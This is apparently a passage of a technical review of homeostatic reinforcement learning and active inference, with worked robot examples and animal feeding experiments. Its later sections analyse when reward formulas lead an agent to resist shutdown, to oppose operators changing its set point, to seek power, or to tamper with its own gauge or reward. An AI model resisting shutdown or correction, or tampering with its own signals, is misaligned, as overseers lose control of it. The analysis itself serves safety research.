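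Suppose the warehouse robot can reach a customer directly in 4 steps, with a 5 percent risk of a flat battery at each step, or through the charger in 8 steps, with a 1 percent risk at each. The direct route succeeds with probability 0.95⁴, or about 0.81, and the longer one with probability 0.99⁸, or about 0.92, so the robot takes the longer route. No bonus for a fast delivery can change this, because time matters only as a tiebreaker between actions with the same probability of success. The drawback is that the robot would also accept an enormous detour to raise its probability of success by a tenth of a percentage point.

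The equation for κ is closer to reinforcement learning than the title of Ringstrom's paper implies. An ordinary agent with γ = 1 would solve the same equation if it received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, and if any violation ended its run. Ringstrom and Schrater's agent also keeps a record of when and where each plan is likely to succeed or fail, which it can reuse when it strings plans together. The probability of success is itself an expected utility, with success worth 1 and failure worth 0. For reaching a single goal, the 2022 agent is therefore not convincing evidence that agency can go beyond maximizing expected utility, which is how a post on the Alignment Forum, *Reward is not necessary*, presents it.

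The argument is stronger for how the agent chooses its goals. Ringstrom's agent prefers goals that increase its *empowerment*, a measure of how much its actions can influence what happens next. If each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach in a given number of steps, so an agent that can reach 8 states has 3 bits of empowerment. At a terminal state, every action leads back to the same state, so empowerment is zero, as *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) points out. An agent that seeks empowerment will therefore tend to avoid death even if it gets no reward for survival.

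How far ahead the robot looks makes a large difference. If it counts only the states it can reach in the next 5 steps, a battery that will last 20 steps gives it the same empowerment as a full one. By the time its empowerment starts to fall, the charger may be out of reach.

### Active inference and drive as surprise

In active inference, a theory that grew out of Friston's free energy principle, the agent's preferences are predictions. Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston (2015), in *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control*, use it to explain reflexes, habits and planned behavior with a single scheme. The agent's model assigns a high probability to the readings of a healthy body. When a reading is improbable, the agent can reduce the mismatch by revising its estimate of the body's state or by acting until the reading fits. Seth and Friston (2016), in *Active interoceptive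 inference and the emotional brain*, interpret the brain's predictions about the body as set points that drive its reflexes. An agent that predicts a body temperature of 37 °C in this sense warms itself when it reads 36 °C.

The word is confusing because the agent also makes forecasts in the ordinary sense. A robot with a draining battery may correctly forecast that the battery will be flat in an hour, while its preferences still give a high probability to a full battery. The robot charges because its forecast differs from its preferences.

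Keramati and Gutkin show how their drive fits into this picture. The *surprise* of an internal state H is −ln p(H), so improbable states have high surprise. They propose that an organism's preferred distribution is

p(H) = e^(−D(H)) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

−ln p(H) = D(H) + ln Z

so surprise equals drive up to a constant. If energy is the only variable, n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is the squared deviation from the set point, and p is a bell curve with Z = √π. The constant ln Z is then about 0.57. At the set point the drive is 0 and the surprise 0.57, and at a deficit of 2 they are 4 and 4.57. The constant cancels when the agent computes a reward:

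r = D(H) − D(H + K) = ln [ p(H + K) / p(H) ]

A meal that removes a deficit of 2 earns a reward of 4 and moves the body to a state about 55 (e⁴) times as probable as the one before the meal.

This translation works for almost any drive function, so it isn't evidence that animals compute probabilities, but it does give the exponents another interpretation. With m = 1, the drive is a sum and the distribution treats hunger and thirst as independent. With n = 4 and m = 2, severe thirst flattens the distribution over energy levels, so one energy level is hardly more surprising than another. This restates the earlier result that thirst makes food less rewarding.

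The two theories differ when the agent is unsure of its own state. An active-inference agent scores each plan by its expected free energy and is most likely to carry out the plans with the lowest scores. *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026) writes the score as a sum of two terms. *Risk* is the distance between the readings the plan is predicted to produce and the preferred ones. *Ambiguity* is the average uncertainty about which reading a given state will produce.

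For example, suppose the warehouse robot's gauge shows only "fine" or "low" and is right 90 percent of the time, and the robot's preferences give "fine" a probability of 0.9. If the robot charges now, its battery will certainly be fine, so the gauge will read "fine" with probability 0.9 and the risk is zero. If it makes another delivery first, its battery has an even chance of being low, so the gauge will read "fine" with probability 0.5 and the risk is 0.51. The ambiguity is 0.33 in both cases because the gauge is the same. The robot therefore prefers charging, which has the lower total, 0.33 compared with 0.84. If the gauge were right only 65 percent of the time, the ambiguity would rise to 0.65, which gives the robot a reason to prefer places where it can measure its battery well. A homeostatic reward has no ambiguity term, so the robot would get no reward for checking its battery unless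 doing so led to better charging.

*On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* (2024) summarizes a study in which Tschantz and colleagues (2022) simulated three levels of control in this framework. The first agent had only reflexes, which corrected its body temperature after it changed. In the second, the set point depended on what the agent inferred about its surroundings, so it could respond to a cue before its temperature changed. The third also had a planner, which predicted how the agent's temperature would deviate from the set point and chose actions accordingly.

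The simulations also showed how such an agent can fail. Its behavior depends on *precision*, the weight it gives to a signal or an expectation. When Tschantz and colleagues altered the precision of the internal signals, the agent became more or less sensitive to changes in its body and failed to correct them properly. When the set point was too imprecise compared with the signals, the agent revised the set point to match its body instead of adjusting its body to match the set point. In the motor example, the agent would accept 84 °C as the new normal temperature. A homeostatic agent with a fixed set point can't fail in this way.

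*Life-inspired Interoceptive Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous and Adaptive Agents* (2023) treats reinforcement learning and active inference as compatible tools for building agents with internal states. This seems reasonable for engineering. A designer who trusts the robot's sensors loses little by using a homeostatic reward, and active inference offers a principled way to handle the uncertainty when the designer doesn't trust them.

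### Can a model emerge from training?

In all of these designs, the designer builds in the model. Horibe and Yoshida (2024), in *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents*, suggest that a homeostatic agent might develop one by itself if its network is recurrent, meaning that it carries information from one step to the next. They build on work by Wang and colleagues on *meta-reinforcement learning*, in which training produces a network that can keep adapting to new situations after its weights have stopped changing. Those agents behaved as if they were planning with a model, although nobody had given them one. They needed their observations, last action and last reward as inputs. Horibe and Yoshida note that a homeostatic agent already senses its surroundings, its movements and its internal state, and that the internal state reveals the reward. They do not test the idea in an experiment.

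Yoshida (2025), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation*, tested part of it. His agent had a single internal variable, energy, with a set point of 0, and it died if its energy reached 1 or −1. At each step it could rest or choose one of three arms. Only one arm held food, and choosing that arm delivered food 90 percent of the time. Energy fell by 0.05 per step and rose by 0.12 with each meal, so an agent that started at the set point and found nothing would die after 20 steps. An agent that chose the arm with food at every step would overeat and die sooner. The food had a 1 percent chance of moving at each step, or about 20 moves in a run of the maximum 2,000 steps.

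Yoshida compared agents that received different inputs. An agent that received only its current energy level did not survive long, except when the food stayed in one place. Agents that also received their previous action survived longer, and they did better with the last four energy readings than with one. This makes sense because a homeostatic reward depends on the change between two readings. A conventional meta-learning agent, which received the reward directly, learned fastest and soon survived for the maximum time.

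The successful agents learned to follow the food when it moved, but it is harder to tell whether they had a model, because Yoshida measured survival time and didn't examine what the network had stored. The agents could have used a simple rule, staying with an arm while energy rose and trying another when it fell. This rule would need the previous action and two energy readings, the same information that made the difference in the experiment. If the network does contain a model, it may represent where the food is without predicting future energy levels. To test this, midway through a run, a researcher could double the rate at which energy falls. An agent with a model of its metabolism should start eating earlier, while one with the simple rule would still look for food in the same way.

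### When the sensors are wrong

The agents described so far mostly had accurate readings of their internal state. In *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026) gave an active-inference agent poor ones. It had to find food and water on a grid of 36 squares for 60 steps, and each of its internal sensors reported the true level only 65 percent of the time. It survived to the end in 19.9 percent of trials. A second agent had the same total accuracy but could shift it between sensors. The sensor for the need it believed most urgent became 90 percent accurate, and the others dropped to about 57 percent. This agent survived in 41.4 percent of trials. Making the sensor for the least urgent need more accurate was worse than keeping all the sensors equally accurate.

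About half of the benefit disappeared when the researchers withheld information about the sharper sensor from the agent's planner. To get the full benefit, the agent therefore needed a good estimate of the current state and also had to consider, when comparing plans, how well it could sense their results.

In *Two Routes*, Grimbly and colleagues compared sharper sensing with stronger preferences, which made water more attractive to a thirsty agent and food more attractive to a hungry one. This time the agent also had to come up for air after drinking, and it could die of thirst, hunger or lack of air. On average, the baseline agent survived for 56 percent of a 120-step run, the agent with sharper sensing for 83 percent, the one with stronger preferences for 67 percent and the one with both for 94 percent. On these 11 layouts of the grid, the effect of stronger preferences alone was uncertain.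 On 72 further layouts, each change improved average survival, and each helped more when combined with the other.

The agents learned what their sensor readings meant while they were acting. Those with stronger preferences stayed further from the lethal limits, so they experienced fewer internal states. Their sensor models were slightly better for the levels they had visited, but worse over the whole range. Similarly, a warehouse robot that always recharges well before its battery runs low could have little data on how its gauge behaves near empty, where a mistake would matter most.

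Averaging many readings reduces random errors but not a constant bias. If the motor's thermometer reads 4 degrees too low, the predicting controller gives its command at a reading of 74 °C, when the motor is really at 78 °C. The motor then reaches 84 °C, which is no better than the simple controller did with an accurate thermometer.

Training may not reveal an error in the sensor that measures an agent's internal state. If the battery gauge reads 10 points too high, a robot with a set point of 70 percent will hold its true charge at 60 and receive the full reward, because the reward is calculated from the same gauge. A model trained on those readings can predict them perfectly and still be wrong about the battery's charge. To find the bias, somebody has to compare the gauge with an independent measurement, such as how far the robot can drive before it stops.

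## When a homeostatic reward makes an agent avoid its own end

An agent with an accurate battery gauge and a good model of its battery may still let the battery run flat if its reward doesn't make that a loss. A terminal state has a value of zero, so the reward formula determines whether dying is better or worse than staying alive. Two formulas that produce equally good regulation in an endless run can lead to opposite preferences once the run can end.

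### The same life under four rewards

Suppose γ = 0.9 and a weak charger keeps the warehouse robot's drive stuck at 2. The robot can continue like this forever or roll off the loading dock and end the run at once.

The simplest homeostatic reward is minus the drive, r = −D. Staying alive then brings −2 at every step, for a discounted total of −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20. Rolling off the dock brings 0, so the robot gets more reward by dying.

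Keramati and Gutkin's reward is the reduction in drive, r = D(before) − D(after). The robot's drive never changes while it stays alive, so it gets a reward of 0 at every step. Death also gives a reward of 0, so the robot has no preference between living and dying.

A designer can make the robot prefer staying alive in two simple ways. The first is to add a bonus of 3 per step to −D, so that each step alive gives a reward of 1 and the total is 10. The second is to keep the difference form and count death as a drive of 10, so that rolling off the dock gives a reward of 2 − 10 = −8.

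| Reward | Staying alive at a drive of 2 | Dying now | Better for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| −D | −20 | 0 | Death |
| D(before) − D(after) | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| 3 − D | 10 | 0 | Life |
| D(before) − D(after), with death as a drive of 10 | 0 | −8 | Life |

If the robot could not die, all four rewards would favor the same policies. The bonus, for example, would add 30 to every policy's total and leave the ranking unchanged.

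### The preference rule

The algebra behind the equivalence of reward and regulation also gives a general rule for the difference form. In an endless run with a bounded drive, the total discounted reward is

D₀ − (1−γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The weights 1−γ, (1−γ)γ, (1−γ)γ² and so on add up to 1, so the second term is an average of the future drive in which earlier steps count for more. If D̄ stands for this average, staying alive is worth D₀ − D̄. When death brings neither reward nor punishment, life is better only if

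D̄ < D₀

The agent prefers life if it expects its drive to be lower, on average, than it is now. Oddly, this means a robot can prefer death when its battery is full and life when it is low. Suppose the robot's drive goes from 0 to 1 to 4 as it works, then back to 0 when it charges, over and over. Just after charging, D₀ is 0 and D̄ is about 1.7, so staying alive is worth −1.7. Just before charging, D₀ is 4 and D̄ is about 1.5, so staying alive is worth 2.5.

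This applies to sudden deaths, which the difference form doesn't discourage because they leave the drive where it was. It does discourage slow deaths, such as from a flat battery, without a separate penalty for death, because the drive has to climb to its limit first and the robot is punished for every step of the climb. In Yoshida's experiment with three arms, starving took 20 steps from the set point. The reward was 100 times the fall in the squared deviation, so a starving agent would lose 100 points on the way. Discounting would reduce the loss to 88 points with γ = 0.99 and to 30 with γ = 0.9. The last step accounts for fewer than 10 of the original 100 points, so a program that gave no reward for the fatal step would still punish starvation. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* uses the same kind of reward without a separate penalty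 for death, and its simulated animals die when a nutrient leaves the permitted range.

If the designer counts death as a drive of D_death, dying is worth D₀ − D_death and staying alive is still worth D₀ − D̄. The present drive cancels out, which leaves

D̄ < D_death

This inequality also covers the other rewards in the table, each of which assigns a drive to death, whether or not the designer meant it to. Under the reward −D, death counts as a drive of 0, the same as a robot in perfect condition. Adding a bonus of 3 raises this implied drive to 3. Under the plain difference form, death counts as whatever the drive is at the time.

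### Positive and negative rewards

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved a more general result about the sign of the reward. They studied AIXI, an idealized, uncomputable agent that can learn any computable environment. AIXI's model assigns probabilities to the agent's next observation, and these can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability of death. If the model gives 0.6 to one observation, 0.3 to another and 0 to all others, the agent has a 0.1 chance of never observing anything again. They proved that, for a reward-maximizing agent, death in this sense is equivalent to entering a state that it can never leave and that always gives a reward of 0.

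They then considered a version of the agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative and some action has a value above zero, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Subtracting 1 from every reward, so that rewards range from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1, is enough to reverse its behavior, although subtracting a constant makes no difference to an agent that can't die.

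A robot with r = −D is close to the second case, since its reward is negative whenever it is away from its set point. However, the result concerns deaths that are available immediately. If the robot can die only by letting its battery run flat, the negative rewards on the way there also count. Suppose its drive is stuck at 2, which gives living a return of −20. If running flat takes it through drives of 4, 6 and 8 before the run ends, that path has a return of −15.9, so the robot would still choose it. If it also had to pass through a drive of 10, the return would be −23.2, and the robot would stay alive.

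Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could serve as a safety device. An agent that gains by ending its run would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so, instead of making itself more intelligent. They acknowledge that such an agent would be dangerous and that a safe way for it to self-destruct would be difficult to design. The device would also fail if the agent found a way to make its rewards positive.

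Researchers have found that an agent with only one life learns badly about death, because it never observes its own death and every risk it survives makes its surroundings look safer. Suppose an agent thinks its surroundings are equally likely to be safe or to have a 10 percent chance of killing it at each step. After surviving 20 steps, it considers the dangerous case only 11 percent likely. An agent that avoids a cliff doesn't become overconfident about the cliff, because surviving elsewhere isn't evidence that it would survive a jump. Simulated agents mostly escape the problem because their training continues after each death. A robot with one expensive body can't keep training after it is destroyed, so its designer has to tell it what is fatal or train it in simulation first.

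### Reward shaping and the last step

Reward shaping shows from another direction why the end of a run matters. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that a designer can add the term

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ without changing which policies are optimal. Φ, called the *potential*, can be any function of the state. As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, this is essentially the only kind of bonus for transitions that is safe in every environment. With Φ = −D, the term is the shaping part of the homeostatic reward, D(before) − γD(after), and what remains is the penalty of (1−γ)D(after) per step.

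*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that over a run of T steps, the shaping terms add up to γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state). The agent can't change the first state, and the term for the last state vanishes if the run never ends. When runs can end, the last state can depend on the agent's actions. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore requires the potential to be zero at every terminal state, because any other value could change the optimal policy.

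Following this advice with a homeostatic reward means counting death as a drive of 0. The robot stuck at a drive of 2 would then earn 2 points for rolling off the dock and 0 for staying alive. Without shaping, it would get 0 for dying and −2 for staying alive, so shaping has preserved its preference for death. If death counts as a drive of 10, the robot prefers to stay alive, but only because that value breaks the rule. Under the rule, the theorem guarantees that shaping preserves whatever policy was optimal before, even if that policy is to die.

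Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021), in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, compared homeostatic rewards from earlier studies on an agent that had to learn to control its own motors. The difference form performed best. One possible explanation is that it gives the agent immediate feedback on each movement, which matters when finding food takes many small movements. Another is that −D gives the agent an incentive to escape future penalties by dying, and the difference form doesn't. A researcher could separate these explanations by counting death as the same high drive under every reward and checking whether the difference form still performed best.

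### Rewards from the probability of survival

Instead of choosing a drive function and then deciding how to treat death, a designer can start from survival. Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, took as the agent's objective the probability of being alive at every one of a given number of steps. He derived the reward

r = ln P(alive at the next step | current state)

Adding the probabilities' logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so an agent with a high total has a high chance of surviving the whole run. Yoshida's 2018 paper on homeostats starts from the same objective.

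This reward matches the objective closely but not exactly, because the average of a logarithm is lower than the logarithm of the average. Suppose one policy always gives the agent a 50 percent chance of surviving the run. Another gives it 99 percent in half of its runs and 10 percent in the other half, depending on luck. The second policy keeps the agent alive more often, 54.5 percent of the time, but its average total reward is −1.16, compared with −0.69 for the first. An agent with this reward therefore gives up some chance of survival to avoid very dangerous runs.

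Yoshida tested the reward on a grid of nine squares with one piece of food and one piece of poison. The agent's battery level E fell by 1 at each step and rose by 5 when it ate the food. The agent's chance of surviving a step was exp(−(E − 60)²/1000), and eating the poison halved this. Apart from the effect of the poison, the reward was therefore −(E − 60)²/1000, which is the negative of a drive with a set point of 60. The agent learned to keep its battery near 60, and the median number of pieces of poison it ate was zero. An agent that acted at random survived a median of fewer than 25 steps.

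Although this reward is never positive and death ended the run, the agent didn't seek a quick death, because the reward penalizes each increase in the chance of dying as soon as the agent takes the risk. For example, an agent stuck at a battery level of 50 gets −0.1 per step and survives each step with a probability of about 0.9. With the discount factor of 0.95 that Yoshida used, its expected total reward is −0.71. Eating the poison immediately subtracts another 0.69 and gives the agent only an even chance of escaping the later penalties, so its expected total falls to −1.10.

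This protection covers only dangers that the survival formula includes. If the grid had an off switch that ended the run but didn't affect P, pressing it would be worth 0, which is better than −0.71. Yoshida's derivation avoids this problem by summing rewards over a fixed number of steps, so death doesn't stop the penalties. But his experiment ended the run at death, as most simulations do.

A designer who uses a survival formula can also measure how survival depends on the agent's internal variables. In their 2025 review, Yoshida and colleagues mention an argument by Hulme and colleagues that the drive function's properties are compatible with survival probability curves from ecology. The equivalent for a robot would be a record of how often it broke down at each level of charge and temperature.

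### Avoiding death without a homeostatic reward

Survival can also be an instrumental goal, as it is for a robot that has to stay on to deliver parcels. Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that an agent with almost any goal has an instrumental reason to preserve itself. If the parcel robot earns 1 point per step from deliveries, its future is worth 10 points with γ = 0.9, so it loses as much by dying as the robot in the table with a bonus of 3 and a drive of 2.

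Turner and colleagues formalized a related argument in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They define the power of a state as, roughly, how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose an agent doesn't discount future rewards, and the reward for each end state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that can choose among three end states gets an average reward of 3/4, one that can choose between two gets 2/3, and one already switched off gets 1/2. If being switched off is one of ten end states, it is the best for only a tenth of reward functions.

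However, their appendix shows that this is not true by definition, because an action that increases an agent's options can still be a detour. In one example, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but the first action is less likely to be optimal.

A statement about most reward functions may not hold for a particular one, such as −D, under which no future is worth more than 0. The homeostatic part of a robot's reward is also a poor guide to whether the robot will avoid death, because most useful robots are rewarded for a task as well. For example, a freshly charged robot with the difference form and an average future drive of 2 would do slightly better by dying. If it also earns 1 point per step from deliveries, staying alive is worth 10 − 2 = 8, so the delivery reward makes it avoid death.

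### What each role of an internal variable produces

An internal variable can have four roles in an agent's design, and these roles contribute differently to the three kinds of behavior that people call self-preservation.

| Role of the variable | Regulation | Termination avoidance | Shutdown resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent observes it | Not by itself | Not by itself | Not by itself |
| The agent is rewarded for it | Yes, under the conditions of the equivalence proof | If the reward makes death worse than the future the agent expects | If being switched off also counts as such a death and the agent can prevent it |
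| It ends the run | Only enough to stay away from the limit | If the agent's future is worth more than 0 | If being switched off also ends the run and the agent can prevent it |
| The agent predicts it | Not by itself | Not by itself | Not by itself |

When a variable affects reward only by ending the run, the agent protects it only when doing so increases its expected discounted reward. Suppose the delivery robot can earn an extra point by making one more trip on a low battery. With γ = 0.9, its later rewards are worth 9 points, so it should accept a risk of up to 11 percent that the battery runs flat. With γ = 0.99, they are worth 99 points, so it should accept a risk of only 1 percent. The designer may have chosen γ to make learning faster, but it also determines how much risk the robot will accept.

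Observation and prediction help an agent preserve itself if it already has a reason to. A robot that can forecast its charge, for example, will turn back from a long trip before its battery is low. But if dying earns the robot more reward than surviving, the same forecast will help it die with the least loss of reward.

### Being switched off

Switching a robot off is usually a sudden end, because it doesn't push any internal variable toward its limit, so the preference rule applies directly. Under the plain difference form, shutdown freezes the robot's drive at its current level.

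Suppose an agent with an energy deficit of 4 and a drive of 16 is about to eat two meals and then stay at its set point. It would lose 15.6 points of future reward if someone switched it off before the first meal, 4 points after the first meal, and none after the second. Its incentive to resist is strongest when its needs are greatest and disappears when it has met them, so a technician could avoid resistance by letting such a machine charge before switching it off.

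A post on the forum GreaterWrong, *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, claims that a homeostatic agent at equilibrium has no strong incentive to prevent people from giving it new goals or tasks, whereas simple maximizers often resist being shut down. The preference rule supports this claim for the plain difference form. But a designer might count every end of the run as a drive of 10, perhaps only to stop the robot from rolling off the loading dock. The robot whose drive cycles through 0, 1 and 4 would then get −10 for being switched off just after charging and −1.7 for staying on, so it would accept a loss of up to 8.3 points to keep the technician away.

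To avoid this, the designer can treat accidents and shutdowns differently. A temporary shutdown isn't a terminal state, and a permanent one can be handled like a time limit. In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, for example, a run ended either when the animal died or after 60,000 steps. A learning algorithm can treat such a limit like death, with no reward after it, or it can estimate the reward the agent would have received if the run had continued. If it handles shutdowns the second way, training doesn't record them as a loss.

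An incentive also has no effect unless the agent can act on it. A robot that plans with a model can do so only if its model includes the switch, the technician and some action that would keep the technician away from the switch.

### Protecting the reading instead of the body

A program computes a homeostatic reward from a sensor reading and a stored set point. An agent that can change the reading or the set point can earn the reward without looking after its body. Animals face a mild version of this problem when they use taste to estimate how well a food will meet their needs, and Keramati and Gutkin suggest that errors in this estimate could lead to harmful eating.

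Under the difference form, no future is worth more than D₀, because the average future drive can't fall below zero. An agent that locks its gauge at the set point reaches this maximum in one step. Starting from a drive of 16, it earns 16 points at once, while an agent that leaves its gauge alone and eats two meals earns 15.6. The first agent's real battery continues to drain, but this doesn't affect its reward.

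A penalty for death can help if the agent can't tamper with the penalty too. Suppose death counts as a drive of 10 and the neglected battery will run flat 20 steps later. With γ = 0.9, the discounted penalty is 1.2 points, so tampering earns 14.8 and charging is better. If the battery lasts for 40 steps, the penalty shrinks to 0.15 points and tampering is better again. With γ = 0.99, the discounted penalty for a death 40 steps away is still 6.7 points.

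In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau considered agents that can rewrite their own inputs using a "delusion box". They argued that a reinforcement learning agent would use the box and, under reasonable assumptions, would then behave like an agent whose only task is to survive. Once it can give itself the highest possible reward at every step, it can lose reward only by ceasing to exist. The argument requires the highest reward to be positive. A homeostatic agent that fixes its gauge at the setpoint gets 0 at every later step under both −D and the difference form, so it has no reason to stay alive afterward. With a bonus for each step, it would behave as Ring and Orseau describe.

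Whether an agent tampers also depends on how it evaluates its plans. If an agent that learns by trial and error happened to disturb its gauge, the reward that followed would lead it to do so again. A robot that plans with a model can avoid this if the model distinguishes the true charge from the reading and the robot computes its drive from the true charge. A plan to tamper with the gauge then scores poorly, because the model predicts that the battery will run flat.

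Changes to the set point raise a separate problem. Suppose a robot's charge and set point are both 7, on a scale from 0 to 10, and its operator moves the set point to 4. If the drive is the squared deviation from the set point, it jumps from 0 to 9. If the program treats this as an ordinary rise in drive, the robot receives a reward of −9 and has a reason to prevent such changes. The designer could fix this by using the same set point to compute both drives in each step, so that the change itself doesn't affect the reward. But if the robot can also move the set point, this fix lets it earn unlimited reward by repeating a cycle. It moves the set point to 4, earns 9 by running its battery down to 4, moves the set point back to 7 and earns another 9 by recharging. The fix is therefore safe only if the robot can't change the set point.

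Tampering can also give a robot a reason to resist people who don't intend to switch it off. If a robot has locked its gauge at the ideal reading while its true drive is 16, it immediately loses 16 points when a technician repairs the gauge. It can regain most of them by charging, but if no charger is within reach at the time of the repair, it loses nearly all 16.

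## Experiments on animals

Experimenters can separate the taste of food from its energy, much as a robot can lock its battery gauge at the set point without charging. Saccharin gives an animal a sweet taste without energy, and a tube into the stomach delivers food without the taste. Hull proposed that outcomes are rewarding because they reduce drive. If so, food through the tube should be a good reward and saccharin should not be rewarding at all. Neither prediction held up well, and drive reduction theory lost much of its support.

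### Food that bypasses the mouth

In 1952, Miller and Kessen compared milk that animals drank with milk that went directly into the stomach through a fistula, a surgical opening. Animals learned with either reward, but they learned faster when they drank the milk. Keramati and Gutkin cite this experiment as evidence that food is not rewarding when it bypasses the mouth. Miller and Kessen concluded the opposite, that Hull was right, because the animals had learned even when the milk went directly into the stomach.

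Garvin Holman's experiments of 1968 were more damaging to Hull. *Garvin L. Holman and Post-Oral Flavor Preference Conditioning* (Sclafani, 2016) describes how Holman failed to repeat an earlier finding that rats would press a bar for food delivered to the stomach. The earlier researchers had run their tube through the nose and used refrigerated food, so each delivery cooled the rat's throat. Holman's rats pressed for cold food delivered this way, but much less for warm food or for food from a tube that bypassed the throat. The few that still fed themselves without the cooling licked and gnawed the bar, and they stopped responding when Holman used a retractable bar that left little chance to lick it. Rats would press if the food came with a weak saccharin solution, but not for that solution alone.

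McFarland found much the same with water in 1969. He trained thirsty animals to peck a green key for water, then disconnected it and introduced a yellow key. The yellow key delivered water to the mouth for one group and the same amount to the stomach for the other. The first group switched to the yellow key, pecked it more and more, and gradually stopped as their thirst went away. The second group never switched to it, even though water in the stomach also relieved thirst. When McFarland delivered different proportions of the water by the two routes, the animals stopped after the same total amount.

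Keramati and Gutkin's reply is that an animal computes its reward from an estimate, K̂, of what the food or water will do, and that it gets this estimate from taste:

r = D(H) − D(H + K̂)

The body still changes by the true amount, K. For an animal with an energy deficit of 4 and no other need, a meal of 2 units by mouth earns a reward of 12. The same meal through a fistula also reduces the deficit to 2, but it earns no reward because K̂, the estimate of K, is zero. In the simulation of McFarland's experiment, pecking rises while the agent learns what the yellow key does and falls as the agent approaches its set point. The model also predicts that animals receiving more of their water by mouth will reach the set point sooner.

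Keramati and Gutkin set the simulated fistula group's estimate to zero, which largely determined how the group behaved. Better evidence for the idea comes from experiments in which animals learn from infusions into the stomach. Holman let hungry rats drink one flavor before an infusion of eggnog into the stomach and another flavor before an infusion of water. They later chose the eggnog flavor about 65 percent of the time, though only for the first 20 minutes of the test. Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, ran a similar experiment on mice. Each lick of one flavored solution triggered an infusion of water into the stomach, and each lick of another triggered an infusion of saline. After three one-hour sessions with each, the mice strongly preferred the flavor that had come with water. Animals can therefore learn what a flavor is worth from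 delayed effects on the body, even though attempts to train lever pressing with such effects have mostly failed. This pattern is what one would expect if the animal is correcting an estimate tied to taste.

However, something other than a reduction in need can also correct the estimate. Sclafani reports that rats with unlimited food still developed a 96 percent preference for a flavor paired with infusions of a starch-derived sugar. Hungry mice learned to prefer a flavor paired with a form of glucose that they couldn't use for energy, but not one paired with fructose, which they could use. Sclafani attributes this to an intestinal sensor that binds glucose but not fructose. If so, the gut also relies on an estimate and could make errors like those caused by saccharin.

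It is also unclear whether food in the stomach needs a sensation in the mouth to be rewarding. In later experiments, hungry mice licked a dry spout to get fat infused into their stomachs, and they licked less when the fat was more concentrated, which kept their calorie intake roughly constant. Sclafani's laboratory confirmed that mice will do this, but Sclafani notes that the spout may have provided the sensation that Holman's rats got from the bar. *Intravascular Food Reward* (Oliveira-Maia, Roberts and colleagues, 2011) describes animals that couldn't taste sweetness but still learned to prefer the side of the cage with sucrose, though not the side with the calorie-free sweetener sucralose. Taste is evidently only one source of the estimate.

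### Saccharin

Keramati and Gutkin explain the appeal of saccharin as an overestimate, since it tastes like something that would reduce hunger. If animals learn from the consequences of eating, though, they should find out. Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, give the estimate a learning rule:

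K̂ ← K̂ + ε(K − K̂)

where ε is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Saccharin provides no energy, so K is zero. With ε = 0.1, the estimate would halve after about seven drinks, and a rat should lose interest quickly.

Gilbert (1972), in *Persistence of palatability-induced polydipsia*, found no such decline. He gave six rats a saccharin solution as their only fluid for 38 days and restricted their food to keep them at about 85 percent of their normal weight. They drank 3.7 times as much of the solution as they had drunk water, and their intake showed no long-term trend. Gilbert also cites Valenstein's observation that rats sometimes prefer saccharin to a glucose solution even when this leads to "avoidable starvation". He acknowledges that the rats' ordinary food contained some sugar, so sweetness may still have predicted energy. Thirst doesn't explain why they drank so much more saccharin solution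 than water.

Other experiments suggest that animals do learn something about saccharin. Beeler, McCutcheon and colleagues (2012), in *Taste uncoupled from nutrition fails to sustain the reinforcing properties of food*, found that taste alone made animals prefer a solution and consume more of it, but was a much weaker reward than taste with nutrition. The animals worked increasingly hard for sucrose but not for saccharin. According to the review *Parallels and Overlap*, animals prefer sucrose to saccharin even when the two are equally sweet. One way to reconcile these results with Gilbert's is to assume that part of the value of sweetness is innate and resists correction. The learning rule would then need a lower limit on K̂ for sweet tastes.

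### Overeating

Keramati and Gutkin give the agent a bonus T for eating very tasty food, which raises the level it defends from the set point H* to H* + T/(2K), where K is the meal size. With a bonus of 4 and meals of 2 units, the level rises by 1 unit. They point out that an agent whose internal reading is too low by the same amount would behave the same way. In their simulation, agents that started 50 units below the set point returned to it on normal food and settled above it on tasty food with the same energy content.

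Oddly, the formula makes the shift grow as the food becomes less nutritious. If each meal contains 1 unit instead of 2 and tastes just as good, the agent settles 2 units above its set point instead of 1. For saccharin, K is zero, so every drink brings the full bonus no matter how much energy the agent has stored. Only another variable, such as stomach fullness, could make the agent stop drinking.

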